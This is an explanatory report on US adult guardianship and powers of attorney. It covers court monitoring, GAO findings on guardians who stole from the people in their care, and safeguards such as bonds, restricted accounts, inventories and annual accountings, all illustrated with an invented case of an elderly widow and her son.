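# Court monitoring of guardians compared with unsupervised powers of attorney

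## Two legal ways to put someone in charge of another person's affairs

An adult who can no longer manage her own money or care needs someone else with the legal authority to do it. In the United States, that authority usually comes from a durable power of attorney that she signed ahead of time. If she never signed one, a court can appoint a guardian, with or without her agreement. A guardian has to report to a judge, while the person holding a power of attorney usually reports to nobody unless somebody asks. State law governs both arrangements, so the procedures and even the names vary by state.

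In an invented case, Ruth is 84 and widowed, and her dementia is getting worse. She owns her house and has $200,000 in savings. Her son Daniel lives across town and is willing to take over paying her bills. How he does this depends on whether Ruth signed a power of attorney while she still had the mental capacity to do so.

### If Ruth signed in time

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes another to act for her. The Department of Justice's *Guardianship*, a public guide to less restrictive options, presents it as a way to plan for incapacity by having someone the principal trusts make financial decisions once she no longer can. Ruth is the principal, and Daniel is the POA agent. Lawyers also call the agent an "attorney-in-fact", though he need not be an attorney.

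A durable power of attorney stays in force after the principal loses capacity. Under the older common-law rule, the agent's authority lapsed at that point, which is when Ruth's family would need it. The document lists what Daniel may do, and Ruth can limit the list, for instance by letting him pay bills and taxes but not sell the house. Medical decisions need a separate health care power of attorney.

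When Ruth's unpaid bills pile up, Daniel takes the power of attorney to the bank. If the bank accepts it, he can start paying the bills. No judge has found Ruth incapable, no official has interviewed either of them, and no public office has a list of what she owned when he began.

Ruth has lost no rights. She can still write checks. As long as she understands what she is doing, she can revoke the power of attorney and choose somebody else.

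### If she did not

Without a power of attorney, being Ruth's son gives Daniel no authority over her savings. If Ruth no longer understands what she would be signing, she cannot grant one now, so someone has to go to court to get that authority.

*Anatomy of a Guardianship* (National Center on Elder Abuse, 2023) follows the guardianship process through a fictional widow, Gloria, whose daughter finds her malnourished and her bank card missing. The process starts with a petition, which can be filed by a relative, a friend, a hospital or adult protective services (the state or local agency that investigates mistreatment of vulnerable adults). The petition names a proposed guardian and gives evidence of need, sometimes with a medical report attached. The person alleged to need a guardian must get written notice, typically 14 days before the hearing, that someone is challenging their right to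 decide for themselves. They can hire a lawyer. Several states provide one in every case, and others do so only in some cases.

The court may then send an investigator, often called a court visitor, to talk to Ruth and look at how she lives. It may also order a clinical evaluation. Capacity depends on the decision, so a diagnosis of dementia is not conclusive. Ruth may be unable to follow a brokerage statement but able to say where she wants to live. At the hearing, most states require "clear and convincing" evidence. Some accept the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, and New Hampshire requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), a report by the National Council on Disability, the federal agency that advises on disability policy.

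These steps may give Ruth little protection. If nobody contests the petition, the hearing may be brief, with few witnesses or none. A committee of the Utah Judicial Council complained in 2009 that courts remove an adult's right to decide "with all the procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket". Uekert and Van Duizend open *Adult Guardianships* (2011), their survey of the field, with that remark, and they wrote it for the National Center for State Courts, which is not hostile to the courts.

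If the judge grants the petition, the order defines Daniel's powers. He files an inventory of Ruth's property, then sends the court regular reports, including annual accountings if he controls her money. The court may also require a bond, which is a surety company's promise to repay losses up to a set sum if he steals or mismanages her property.

If Gloria's daughter already holds her mother's power of attorney, she may be able to step in without petitioning a court, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse. But a court can still appoint a guardian for someone who has a valid power of attorney, either because the document doesn't grant enough authority or because the agent is stealing from them. The judge then decides how much authority, if any, the agent keeps. Sometimes a guardianship begins because nobody checked for a power of attorney. For example, a hospital that wants to discharge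 a patient to a nursing home may petition for a guardian without searching for relatives who hold one.

### The same duty, checked by different people

A guardian is a person or body that a court appoints to make decisions for an adult it has found unable to make them. The guardian can be a relative, a paid professional, a private agency or a public office. According to the Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview*, most guardians are family members or others close to the person. In many states, a "guardian" decides about health, housing and daily life, while a "conservator" handles money and property. Other states call the second job "guardian of the estate", and California calls the whole process conservatorship, as Brennan-Krohn explained in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Here "guardian" covers both jobs unless the difference matters.

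Guardians and POA agents both owe fiduciary duties, which means they must act loyally and carefully in the other person's interest, not their own. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard for guardians as the highest in law, including honesty, confidentiality and the avoidance of conflicts of interest. A POA agent's duties come from state statutes and the document itself, and they differ in some details, but the core duties are the same. Daniel may not take Ruth's savings for himself under either arrangement.

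Suppose he takes $30,000 anyway to pay off his own debts. If he is Ruth's guardian, his next accounting is due on a set date. It has to start from the balance he reported last year (or from the inventory, if it is his first) and show where the $30,000 went. He can invent expenses or fail to file, but a clerk could notice the false accounting or the missing one. If he is her agent under a POA, he has no such deadline. The theft is just as much a breach of duty, but it comes to light only if Ruth, a relative, the bank or somebody else becomes suspicious and pursues it.

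The law expects much the same conduct from guardians and from people who hold a power of attorney. The main difference is that a court monitors guardians.

### What an order takes away

Ruth could lose legal rights under a guardianship, in addition to paying fees. Uekert and Van Duizend write that a person under full (or "plenary") guardianship loses the right to manage her money, buy or sell property, consent to medical treatment, marry, vote and enter into contracts. The guardian may also decide where she lives and who visits her. State laws differ on particular rights, including voting. A judge can instead order a limited guardianship, which gives the guardian only the powers listed in the order and leaves Ruth the rest. She might, for example, lose control of the savings account but still choose where to live.

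The National Council on Disability repeats an old description of guardianship as "a kind of civil death". One person with a disability told the council's interviewers that having a guardian would feel like being a prisoner. Other interviewees saw it quite differently. A lawyer at a public guardian's office asked what happens when somebody who reads at a second-grade level signs a contract and turns out to have sold the house. (There were 46 interviews, and the council does not claim they are representative.)

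A power of attorney lets Daniel act for Ruth, but it does not stop Ruth from acting for herself. If a man at the door persuades her to sign over her house, then to get it back Daniel may have to sue and prove she lacked capacity. A guardianship order can remove her legal power to sign over the house in advance. Some families need this protection, which no private document can provide.

The law treats guardianship as a last resort because it removes the rights of an adult who has usually done nothing wrong. The Department of Justice describes the court's test in three parts: the person cannot make critical decisions alone, no other arrangement is in place, and she or her property would be at risk of substantial harm without the court. A power of attorney can count as another arrangement, so if Ruth had signed one, Daniel's petition might well fail, and it probably should.

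Guardianship has alternatives other than a power of attorney. Ruth could have put her house and savings in a trust. The Social Security Administration can name a representative payee, who receives and spends her benefits but has no authority over her other property. In supported decision-making, she keeps making her own choices, and people she trusts help her understand and communicate them. Some states let a judge authorize a single transaction without continuing to supervise her affairs.

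Guardianship is also hard to end. Every state has a procedure for restoring a person's rights, but the person may not know about it, and some lawyers will not take a client whom a court has declared unable to hire a lawyer. Some guardians oppose restoration. If the person has dementia, restoration may never be considered. If Ruth gets a guardian at 84, she will probably have one until she dies.

### Why a court keeps watching

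In a guardianship, the court's work begins when it appoints a guardian, and it can go on for decades when the person under guardianship is a young adult with an intellectual disability. In most other civil cases, the court's job ends with the judgment, and the winner has to come back and complain if the loser does not pay.

The legal basis for guardianship is parens patriae (Latin for "parent of the country"), the state's power to protect people who cannot protect themselves. Hurme and Robinson, in *What's Working in Guardianship Monitoring* (2022), trace the court's duty to monitor directly to this doctrine. The guardian exercises authority that belongs to the state. A Maryland judge wrote in 1979 that "the court is the guardian" and that the individual with the title is merely its agent. Ohio law makes the court the superior guardian. On this view, a judge who appoints Daniel and never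 looks at the file again has neglected his own job.

There is also a practical reason, and it may be the stronger one. The person a bad guardian hurts is someone the court has just declared legally incapable. She may not notice the theft, and if she does, she may have no phone, no money for a lawyer and no credibility with anyone she tells. The lawyer who represented her at the hearing is often no longer involved. Hurme and Robinson report a 2020 survey of judges, court staff and guardians in which 40% of respondents said the court dismisses the adult's attorney after the appointment, and only 8.5% said the attorney routinely stays active. The survey went out over guardianship mailing lists and drew 544 replies, so the percentages reflect the experience of people who chose to answer, not a measured rate across courts. Even so, the 8.5% figure would have to be far too low for the attorney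 to be a reliable safeguard.

The practical reason for court monitoring applies to Ruth under either arrangement. Dementia makes her no better at catching a dishonest agent under a power of attorney than a dishonest guardian. If anything, she is worse off with an agent, since there is no case file for anyone to reopen. The parens patriae reason doesn't apply to the power of attorney, because Daniel's authority came from Ruth rather than the state. She gave it to him while she could still judge him, and she kept her own rights. The law therefore relies heavily on her consent to justify lighter oversight. Her consent is good evidence of what Daniel was like when she signed, but much weaker evidence of what he was like after he lost his job six years later.

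Uekert and Van Duizend warned in 2011 that abuse outside the guardianship system typically goes undetected unless someone breaks a criminal law. They thought notorious cases might eventually lead to calls for some oversight of powers of attorney.

### How many people, and how much money

In 2016, the National Center for State Courts estimated that the United States had 1.3 million open adult guardianship cases and that courts oversaw about $50 billion in assets. That is roughly one case for every 200 adults. Teaster and colleagues still gave 1.3 million as the best estimate in their review for the Justice Department, but noted that it rests on varying reports from selected states.

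Nobody should lean on it very hard. The National Center for State Courts, in *Limitations of "official" statistics*, asks how many guardianship cases there are and answers: "We do not know." The center's earlier attempt, by Uekert and Van Duizend, shows why. Only four jurisdictions could separate their active adult guardianships from everything else on the docket in 2008:

| Jurisdiction | Active cases | Per 100,000 adults |
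|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 6,783 | 1,440 |
| Arkansas | 29,985 | 1,408 |
| Ohio | 38,857 | 453 |
| District of Columbia | 1,714 | 362 |

The 2011 estimate of 1.5 million guardianship cases came from applying the combined rate in the jurisdictions counted, 664 cases per 100,000 adults, to the whole country. The District of Columbia's rate alone would give about 830,000 cases, and Vermont's about 3.3 million. The published range was similarly wide, from under 1 million to over 3 million. We therefore can't tell from the apparent fall to 1.3 million in 2016 whether guardianship is becoming rarer. Nor can we infer growth from the apparent rise since 1987, because the Associated Press estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 that year covered only older people.

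Dividing the $50 billion by 1.3 million (about $38,000 each, a fifth of Ruth's savings) does not give the size of a typical estate, because the $50 billion relates to conservatorship cases and many guardians control no property.

Counts of guardianships are improving slowly. Teaster and colleagues found at least 14 states whose court systems could readily produce a total. The Legal Services Corporation's *Understanding Adult Guardianship Through Civil Court Data* (2025) maps cases by state from 2016 to 2023, but it counts only the new cases each year, so it leaves out a guardianship that began in 2009 and is still active. Florida launched a statewide guardianship database in 2024. OPPAGA, the legislature's research office, found in *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025) that the database was working but its data were incomplete, partly because no unique identifier links a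 guardian to all of his cases.

There is not even a poor estimate of how many powers of attorney exist, because people sign them at home or in lawyers' offices and keep them privately. In most cases, no court learns of them.

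## What federal investigators found about guardians who stole

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, examined guardianship five times between 2004 and 2016. It has no authority over guardians, but it can survey the courts, read court files and make recommendations to federal agencies.

### Courts that could not count their cases

For *Guardianships* (2004), GAO surveyed courts in California, Florida and New York, the three states with the largest elderly populations. It received answers from 42 of California's 58 courts, 55 of Florida's 67, and 9 of New York's 12 judicial districts.

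Eighty-two of those 106 did not say how many adults they had under guardianship. Only six gave a number for people aged 65 and older, and one of the six said it had none. A court that doesn't know how many guardians it supervises will struggle to know how many accountings are missing.

Nearly every state required guardians to report on the condition and finances of the person in their care, but fewer than half required courts to review the reports. By their own account, nearly all the surveyed courts had someone review them. Most said they lacked the money for proper oversight. In each state, no more than a fifth of the judges who heard guardianship cases spent most of their time on them.

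California had set up a registry of private professional guardians in 1999 and told its courts to notify the registry whenever a complaint proved valid. By April 2003 the registry listed 463 guardians, and the courts had sent it one notice. Perhaps California's professionals were remarkably honest. But 11 California courts told GAO that they had convicted guardians of crimes against the people in their care, so it seems likelier that the courts weren't sending notices. (Some of the convicted guardians may have been relatives, who were never on the registry.)

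Some of the abuses that courts and agencies described to the investigators were poorly hidden. One New York guardian and an employee of the guardian's law firm took a cake and flowers to a nursing home resident on her birthday, then billed her $850 for the visit at legal rates. Another guardian charged $300 a trip to deposit a $50 Social Security check. A guardian can list charges like these openly in an accounting, and they will go through unless someone reads the accounting and objects.

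The investigators also wanted to know whether court supervision made a difference. GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services look for ways to compile data on abuse in three groups: people who had granted a durable power of attorney, people with a guardian or representative payee, and people with neither. The department supported new questions in an annual survey of adult protective services agencies, and eight states and one territory then reported at least one case of alleged abuse "by a guardian or someone with power of attorney". GAO closed the recommendation as implemented, but the answers cannot show which group did worse because the wording combines supervised guardians with unsupervised holders of powers of attorney.

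GAO's *Guardianships* (2006), a follow-up testimony to the Senate, reported little progress. Although 14 states amended their guardianship statutes in 2004 and at least 15 did in 2005, the data had barely improved. Only 11 states could say how alleged abusers were related to their victims, and guardians were not often among those alleged abusers. When the American Bar Association asked states whether they wanted to compile guardianship data, 12 of the 33 that responded said no because the barriers were too great.

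### Twenty closed cases

Four years after examining the courts, GAO investigated guardians for *Guardianships* (2010). It collected hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and theft from 45 states and the District of Columbia, covering 1990 to 2010. One lawyer supplied information on more than 300 of them. GAO could not determine whether abuse was widespread, and it warned readers not to treat allegations as proof.

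The investigators then chose 20 cases to study closely. Each was a closed case with a criminal conviction or a finding of civil or administrative liability in the previous 15 years, and at least one victim aged 50 or older. They favored cases involving professional guardians, agencies responsible for many people, or relatives who had taken large sums. They also considered location, the number of victims and whether federal benefits were involved. The cases came from 15 states and the District of Columbia.

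GAO found that guardians in these cases stole or otherwise improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. An average would be misleading because one Alaska agency accounts for at least 78 of the victims, and one Colorado accountant for about $2 million of the money. A Washington agency accounts for another 15 victims, although the summary of its case describes overdue reports and deaths the agency failed to report to the court, and mentions no stolen money.

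GAO sorted the failures into three kinds, and many cases involved more than one:

| Failure | Cases out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The court did not screen the guardian adequately | 6 |
| The court did not oversee the guardian after appointment | 12 |
| Courts and federal agencies did not tell each other about the abuse | 11 |

Courts could have avoided the screening failures with little investigation. An Iowa court gave an accountant control of an estate worth hundreds of thousands of dollars five years after the federal government had filed a $25,783 tax lien against him. A Washington court appointed a professional guardian who had $87,000 in tax liens, and she received another for $31,000 a month later. She kept the appointment, and in 2010 she was guardian to 86 people.

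An Oklahoma lawyer filed no annual accounting in ten years as a conservator and misappropriated $175,000. In Arizona, a niece made improper gifts and loans to her children. Her attorney recorded them in two annual accountings filed with the court, but he neither stopped her nor alerted the judge.

The most lurid case in GAO's 2010 report may not have involved a supervising court. A Missouri cab driver with a conviction for armed robbery took more than $640,000 from a retired antiques dealer with Alzheimer's disease, whom police found in a diaper in the driver's basement. GAO lists the driver as a guardian and conservator. But law enforcement officials told the investigators that no probate hearing took place, because the older man appeared to consent, and that the driver gained control through documents the two of them signed. That arrangement sounds much more like a private power of attorney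 than a guardianship. If so, GAO counted the case against the courts when it is evidence about what happens without one.

### How the money left in three cases

The Colorado accountant was conservator for a 101-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. He moved $1 million of her money into his own company and then bought an athletic club specializing in handball. Almost $1 million more went to family and friends as improper or bogus loans. Her niece said the family had to mortgage the woman's house to cover monthly bills, including $6,000 in nursing home fees.

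For three years, the guardian filed none of the interim reports that would have shown the court what fees he was charging. Relatives asked about the missing reports, which were themselves a warning sign, but the court's examiners replied that they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with the case.

He faced little federal scrutiny either. He never applied to be the woman's Social Security payee, so the Social Security Administration had no reason to monitor him. After the court removed him as conservator, it apparently failed to tell the Office of Personnel Management, which pays federal pensions, and he remained her pension payee. A judge eventually sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

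In a North Carolina case, the guardian did file paperwork, but it was false. He was a lawyer and former president of the county bar association, and his ward was a Second World War veteran who had been under the court's care since leaving the military in 1946. According to the federal indictment, the lawyer took $332,730 over 14 years, partly by cashing a certificate of deposit worth $163,000. He certified a bank balance of $356,142 when the account held $21,792. A statement obtained directly from the bank would have revealed the $334,350 discrepancy, which is almost exactly the amount he stole.

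The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which paid the man's benefits through the same lawyer, suspended the lawyer as payee when he failed to file accountings two years in a row. After he sent them in, the VA reinstated him and resumed the payments without telling the local court. Its staff had treated the missing accountings as a paperwork problem that he could fix by filing them. Late filing may not have seemed unusual to them. In a separate review, quoted in the National Association to Stop Guardian Abuse's *About the GAO*, investigators estimated that nearly 40% of the VA fiduciaries who owed financial reports filed them late.

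The District of Columbia guardian was a lawyer who did not steal anything herself. She handed most of her work as conservator to a secretary she had hired after defending her against theft charges. The secretary forged the lawyer's signature on 34 checks, worth more than $42,000, from the account of an 83-year-old woman who had worked for the Merchant Marine. The secretary also took $5,150 from a second client, a 71-year-old with dementia and schizophrenia, and put $3,000 of it into the first woman's account, apparently to hide the thefts.

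When the secretary vanished, the lawyer didn't look at the bank statements. Later secretaries told her something was wrong with the account, and she fired each of them as incompetent. She also failed to collect $39,000 in rent owed to the 71-year-old woman over more than four years, and didn't pay the property taxes on the woman's house. The city auctioned the house, and the woman became homeless. The lawyer wrote to the court that the woman preferred to live in shelters.

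By the time the court discovered the thefts, the older woman had died. But the lawyer was bonded, and when the court ordered $97,000 in restitution, the bond companies paid all but $27,000, which the younger woman's estate was still owed in 2010. Most of the other large thefts ended worse for the victims, as GAO's figures for repayment in mid-2010 show:

| Guardian | Restitution or judgment | Repaid | Who paid |
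|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado accountant | over $2.5 million | $4,366 | the guardian |
| North Carolina lawyer | $467,000 | $3,112 | the guardian |
| New York lawyer | $403,149 | nothing | nobody |
| Arizona niece | $235,561 | $235,561 | mostly her insurer |
| District of Columbia lawyer | $97,000 | about $70,000 | bond companies |

The Colorado accountant went to prison, but his sentence returned almost nothing to the woman he robbed. In these five cases, victims recovered a large share of their losses only when a third party with money had promised in advance to pay.

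### Two applicants who did not exist

The 2010 investigation also included an undercover test of how states screen professional guardians. Thirteen states at the time offered certification, which was meant to assure courts that a guardian was qualified. The investigators invented two people, one with a credit score of 528, $30,000 of debt and a repossessed car, and another who used a dead person's Social Security number.

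Both applicants met the certification requirements in all four states where they applied: Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. Nobody checked their credit, validated a Social Security number or verified their qualifications. One claimed a law degree, and the other claimed three years' experience at a guardianship firm that did not exist. For Illinois and Nevada, they passed a national examination and showed the proctor fake Virginia driver's licenses. New York required a seven-hour course with no test. North Carolina's guardianship association sent them identification badges.

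New York law barred people with felony convictions from serving as guardians, but court officials told GAO they did not run criminal checks on certified guardians and relied on applicants to disclose their convictions.

GAO deliberately picked states that required neither fingerprints nor lengthy training, partly because fingerprints could have exposed its own staff, so the result is weak evidence about the other nine programs. The investigators did study for the examinations and pass them, and a judge would still have had to choose them for a particular case. But officials in Illinois and Nevada said their local courts ran no background or credit checks, so a judge there might not have screened them any further. Ruth's son Daniel would probably never have faced the certification screening, because states that require certification generally exempt relatives.

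Bonding companies may catch what a court misses, since many of them check credit. In another Arizona case, a judge allowed a different niece to sell her aunt's ranch on condition that she obtain a bond. She couldn't get one because of her poor credit and an earlier bankruptcy, but nobody stopped the sale, and she took $150,000.

### What Social Security would not tell the courts

In 11 of the 20 cases, courts and federal agencies had failed to share what they knew. GAO's *Incapacitated Adults* (2011) examined this problem. Both the Social Security Administration and the VA have records of payees who misused benefits. A judge considering a new guardian would want to know whether the candidate had already stolen someone else's Social Security benefits. Courts had few other ways of finding out, since only 13 states ran criminal background checks on every prospective guardian.

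In *Incapacitated Adults*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Brown (2011) explained why Social Security refused to share information with state courts. The Privacy Act lets an agency disclose personal records without consent if it has published a "routine use" that covers the disclosure. Social Security had not published one for state courts. Officials considered such sharing incompatible with the purpose for which they had collected the information. They also said that helping state courts was outside the agency's mission, so it would have to charge them for the data. The VA, by contrast, gave courts information about its beneficiaries in guardianship cases on request.

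GAO recommended that Social Security do whatever was necessary to answer courts' requests, including asking Congress to change the law. Social Security still disagreed in fiscal year 2017, arguing in part that guardians served as payees in only 1% of its cases. In 2003 it had about 6.9 million beneficiaries with payees, and 1% of that is roughly 69,000 people. The 1% also excludes payees who steal and later ask a court to make them guardians, because they are not yet guardians when they apply.

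Brown also described a gap in knowledge that matters more for designing oversight. Experts had published lists of promising ways to monitor guardians, but courts with little money were slow to adopt them. She thought courts might hesitate to pay for these methods without evidence that they were feasible and effective. GAO asked the Department of Health and Human Services to consider pilot projects to test them. The department's Administration on Aging later funded seven grants to strengthen legal services for older people, and the objectives included working with state courts on guardianship. GAO counted this as implementing its recommendation, though grants for legal services are not a trial of whether reading guardians' accountings prevents theft.

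### Why the cases give no rate of abuse

GAO had been looking into guardians for over a decade when it concluded in *Elder Abuse* (2016) that the national extent of abuse by guardians was unknown. Officials from courts in six states could not provide reliable figures. The report describes eight more closed cases. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *GAO Study Confirms Advisor Concern for Client Elder Abuse*, six involved professional guardians or an assistant and two involved relatives. In Virginia, a woman spent $11,645 of her 83-year-old aunt's money on a pickup truck for a friend. In Texas, a professional guardian with more than 50 people in her care went months without contacting some of them, who were in facilities 400 miles away. GAO called the eight cases "nongeneralizable" and made no recommendations. The report appears to be GAO's latest on guardianship.

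GAO stated that its 2010 cases also can't be generalized to all guardians. Investigators selected only cases in which somebody had already established wrongdoing, and they stopped at 20 because that was enough for their purpose. Dividing the 158 victims by the estimated 1.3 million open guardianships gives about one in 8,000, but that figure is worthless as an estimate of how common theft by guardians is.

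The 20 cases are not a representative sample of proven abuse by guardians. Most guardians are relatives or friends, but only four of the cases clearly involve a relative, because the investigators looked for cases with professional guardians and large losses.

The cases cannot show how much difference good oversight would have made. Courts failed to oversee the guardian in 12 of the 20 cases, or 60%. But if courts neglect 60% of all guardianships, including those run by honest people, one would expect that result even if neglect had no effect on theft. The investigators could not rule this out because they had no comparison group of guardians who did not steal. The individual cases do show that an examiner can ignore three years of missing reports and that a lawyer can overstate a bank balance by more than $300,000.

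Critics of the courts accept that the cases don't establish a rate of abuse, but say the true rate is probably higher than the lack of official data suggests. Jaye Martin, who ran Legal Services for the Elderly in Maine, told senators in 2016 that "rampant abuse will come to light" once somebody collects data and monitors guardians. Gurnon, in *If Your Parent Has a Guardian, Be On Guard*, recounts a case from Martin's testimony. A daughter kept her mother, who was in her 80s, in unsafe conditions and tried to force her to sign a power of attorney. The mother refused, escaped and flagged down a driver. During the mother's brief hospital stay, the daughter petitioned for guardianship, and she then put her mother in a nursing home. Nobody filed any documents with the court after the guardianship order.

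A case like that could not have been in the 2010 sample, since no court had found anybody liable. A count of proven cases can also make a court that audits carefully look worse than one that never opens its files, because audits may lead to more proven cases. Prosecutors' decisions limit the evidence further. Financial Advisor's *Senators GAO Decry Elder Financial Abuse by Guardians* reports that the investigators themselves cautioned in 2016 that many elder abuse cases are never prosecuted.

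Even among the 20, discovery sometimes depended on luck. A Kansas social worker and his wife sexually abused residents of their group home for almost two decades, until children on a school bus saw residents working naked on the couple's farm. The judge who sentenced the wife said he was convinced that the home would otherwise still be open. In California, two employees of a county public guardian's office stole from 20 clients, and nobody audited the accounts of the hundreds of other clients.

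The critics are right that the sample misses hidden abuse, and the Kansas and California cases suggest that some exists. But missing documents can't show that abuse is "rampant", because a guardian who files nothing may be stealing or may be an exhausted daughter who didn't know about the form. Telling the two apart would require examining guardianships chosen at random, including those nobody has complained about.

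In June 2021 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Robert Casey wrote to the Attorney General and the Secretary of Health and Human Services about collecting data on abuse and fraud by guardians. Their letter prompted the federally funded *Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data*, which discusses the barriers to collecting such data.

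## Securing and tracking the money: bonds, inventories and annual accountings

A court that makes Daniel conservator for his mother, Ruth, can protect her $200,000 in two ways. Before he starts, it can put part of the money in a locked account and require a bond to cover the rest. Later, it can require him to file accountings showing where the money went. Unlike the locked account, an accounting protects Ruth only if somebody checks it.

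The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, approved the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act in 2017. The act is the closest thing the states have to a common text, but it has no force until a legislature enacts it, and legislatures change it. Maine and Washington have adopted versions. The Kansas Judicial Council's *Proposed Legislation to enact the Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction* (2024) recommended a modified version, and a bill to enact it, the Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2359* (2025), followed.

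### Screening the guardian

New Jersey screens guardians' backgrounds and requires them to tell the court about any later change in their criminal or civil judgment history, according to The Legal 500's *New Jersey Guardianships* (2026). The continuing duty is useful because a guardian who was solvent at the hearing may be insolvent five years later, but it depends on guardians to report the changes themselves. *Implementation Guide for Modernizing Conservatorship Monitoring* (Boyko, Holt and colleagues, 2019), written for the National Center for State Courts, reports that Texas has since 2018 required guardians to register with a state commission, complete online training and submit to a criminal background check. It also reports that Minnesota doesn't license or certify professional conservators, although they manage about a third of the state's cases.

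A criminal records check costs little, whether the applicant or the court pays, and it can keep out people with convictions for theft. It can't identify someone who hasn't stolen yet, so Daniel would pass. A credit report might reveal more, since debts give a person a motive to steal, but GAO's test with invented applicants showed that a state can certify guardians without looking at one.

### Bonds

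A bond would compensate Ruth if her son Daniel stole from her, but it wouldn't prevent the theft unless the surety company checked his credit and turned him down. After paying a claim, the company would try to recover the money from him. The premium usually comes out of the estate, so Ruth would be paying for the bond herself.

Maine's statute, printed in FindLaw's *Bond or alternative asset-protection arrangement* (2025), sets the bond at the value of the estate plus one year's estimated income, minus any money or real estate that the conservator can't withdraw or sell without a court order. Ruth has $200,000 in savings, a house worth $300,000 and an income of $30,000 a year. The bond is $530,000 if Daniel may sell the house without the court's permission, and $230,000 if he may not.

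A Maine judge must require a conservator to provide a bond or equivalent protection once an estate reaches $50,000. The judge may waive this only after finding that the person under conservatorship doesn't need the protection, and can't waive it for someone who works as a conservator for pay. Financial institutions qualified to do trust business and public conservators are exempt. The judge may also excuse a spouse, but there is no exemption for Daniel as Ruth's son.

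The $50,000 threshold is fairly new. Justia's *Bond or alternative asset-protection arrangement* (2018) gives a version with no minimum. Exempting small estates saves them the premium but leaves their owners without a bond's protection, and $40,000 may be all an owner has.

Courts also need to adjust bonds as estates change. Farrow (2022), a reviewer for Minnesota's courts, found a conservator who managed $399,662 in assets that counted toward the bond requirement but had a bond of $50,000. If the conservator had taken all of those assets, the surety would have owed about an eighth of their value.

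### Restricted accounts

A judge can put the money where Daniel can't spend it instead of insuring it. A bill in the Washington State Legislature defined this arrangement as a signed receipt in which the bank confirms that it holds the person's cash or securities "subject to withdrawal only by order of the court". The bank's signature matters because a restriction recorded only in the court file won't stop a teller from giving Daniel the money.

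Suppose the judge orders $150,000 of Ruth's savings into a restricted account. Under Maine's formula, the bond falls to $80,000, and the premium should fall with it. Daniel has $50,000 left, which lasts about a year and a half if Ruth spends $32,000 a year more than she receives. Then he has to ask the judge to release more. Asking takes time and may require a lawyer, which is the main objection to restricting too much. But for money that Ruth won't need for several years, few safeguards are better than a restricted account. As long as the bank honors the restriction, Daniel can't steal the money, and nobody needs to check a year of transactions to make sure he hasn't.

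### The inventory and the plan

The accountings start from the figure in the inventory. The uniform act gives a conservator 60 days after appointment to file the inventory. Minnesota also allows 60 days, and Indiana allows 90.

Daniel would use the Kansas Judicial Council's *Conservatorship Inventory* (2025) to list Ruth's house and its estimated market value, each bank and investment account with its balance, her vehicles, and any other possession worth $1,000 or more, including whatever is in her safe deposit box. He would add her monthly income and her debts. He would also enter the size of his bond, the total in restricted accounts and the total outside them, so a judge could quickly see whether the bond is large enough. He would sign the form under penalty of perjury and record sending copies to Ruth and her lawyer.

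Preparing an inventory takes Daniel some time and may cost Ruth an appraisal fee. A court has little reason to waive the inventory, because it would then have nothing to check the later accountings against.

The weakness of the inventory is that Daniel writes it. If he leaves out a $15,000 savings account, every accounting he files for the rest of Ruth's life can balance without it. Someone might find the account if the interest appears on her tax return or her sister remembers it. Boyko reported in *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* that auditors in Minnesota had discovered investment accounts missing from conservators' filings. She managed the state's audit program and later led the work on the 2019 guide.

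Some courts also require a financial plan, which is a budget for Ruth's care. Under the uniform act, it is due within the same 60 days. Daniel would estimate his fees, explain how he will involve Ruth in decisions about her money, and predict how long the conservatorship will last. Hurme and Robinson point out that a court can check the spending in his accountings against the plan. A relative who has a copy can do the same. In their 2020 survey, 29% of respondents said courts consistently required such plans, and another 10.7% said courts sometimes did.

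### An accounting that balances

In Minnesota, a conservator files an accounting with the court every year on the anniversary of appointment, while Indiana requires one only every two years. In New Jersey, the judgment normally specifies whether the guardian files a short or a comprehensive accounting form.

Some Minnesota counties used to excuse conservators from accounting for amounts under $3,000, or even under $10,000. Boyko told the senators that these waivers had hidden how poorly many conservators understood their responsibilities.

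Suppose Daniel has spent $9,000 of Ruth's money on his own credit card bill, and he calls it home repairs. The first column shows the accounting he files at the end of the year, and the second shows what he did with the money:

| | As filed | As spent |
|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Social Security, pension and interest | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |
| Home care aides | −$28,000 | −$28,000 |
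| Food, utilities and household | −$11,000 | −$11,000 |
| Property tax and insurance | −$7,000 | −$7,000 |
| Medical bills | −$3,000 | −$3,000 |
| Home repairs | −$13,000 | −$4,000 |
| Daniel's credit card | $0 | −$9,000 |
| Closing balance | $168,000 | $168,000 |

Ruth began with $200,000, received $30,000 and spent $62,000, which leaves $168,000. The accounting balances because moving $9,000 from one line to another doesn't change the total. The closing balance is also true, so a clerk who asked the bank for the year-end figure would get the same $168,000. The North Carolina lawyer in GAO's 2010 report should have been easier to catch, because he certified money that was no longer in the account.

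If Daniel takes the $9,000, Ruth's savings fall by $32,000 that year instead of $23,000. If he took the same amount every year, her $200,000 would last a little over six years instead of nearly nine.

A full year of bank statements would probably expose Daniel, because they would show a payment to a credit card company rather than to a roofer. The statements should come directly from the bank, since he could alter any that passed through his hands. If he had withdrawn cash instead, they would show the withdrawals but not what he bought.

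An auditor could also ask for receipts, and Daniel would then need an invoice for $9,000 of work that nobody did. Boyko describes invoices that conservators created themselves, including one for a prepaid burial account that didn't exist. The auditor can check an invoice by phoning the contractor or looking for a building permit. Checking is harder when a relative did some of the work. Boyko's examples include household repairs by unqualified family members, done without permits and billed at professional rates. The invoice and the repair may both be real, and then the auditor has to decide what the job was worth.

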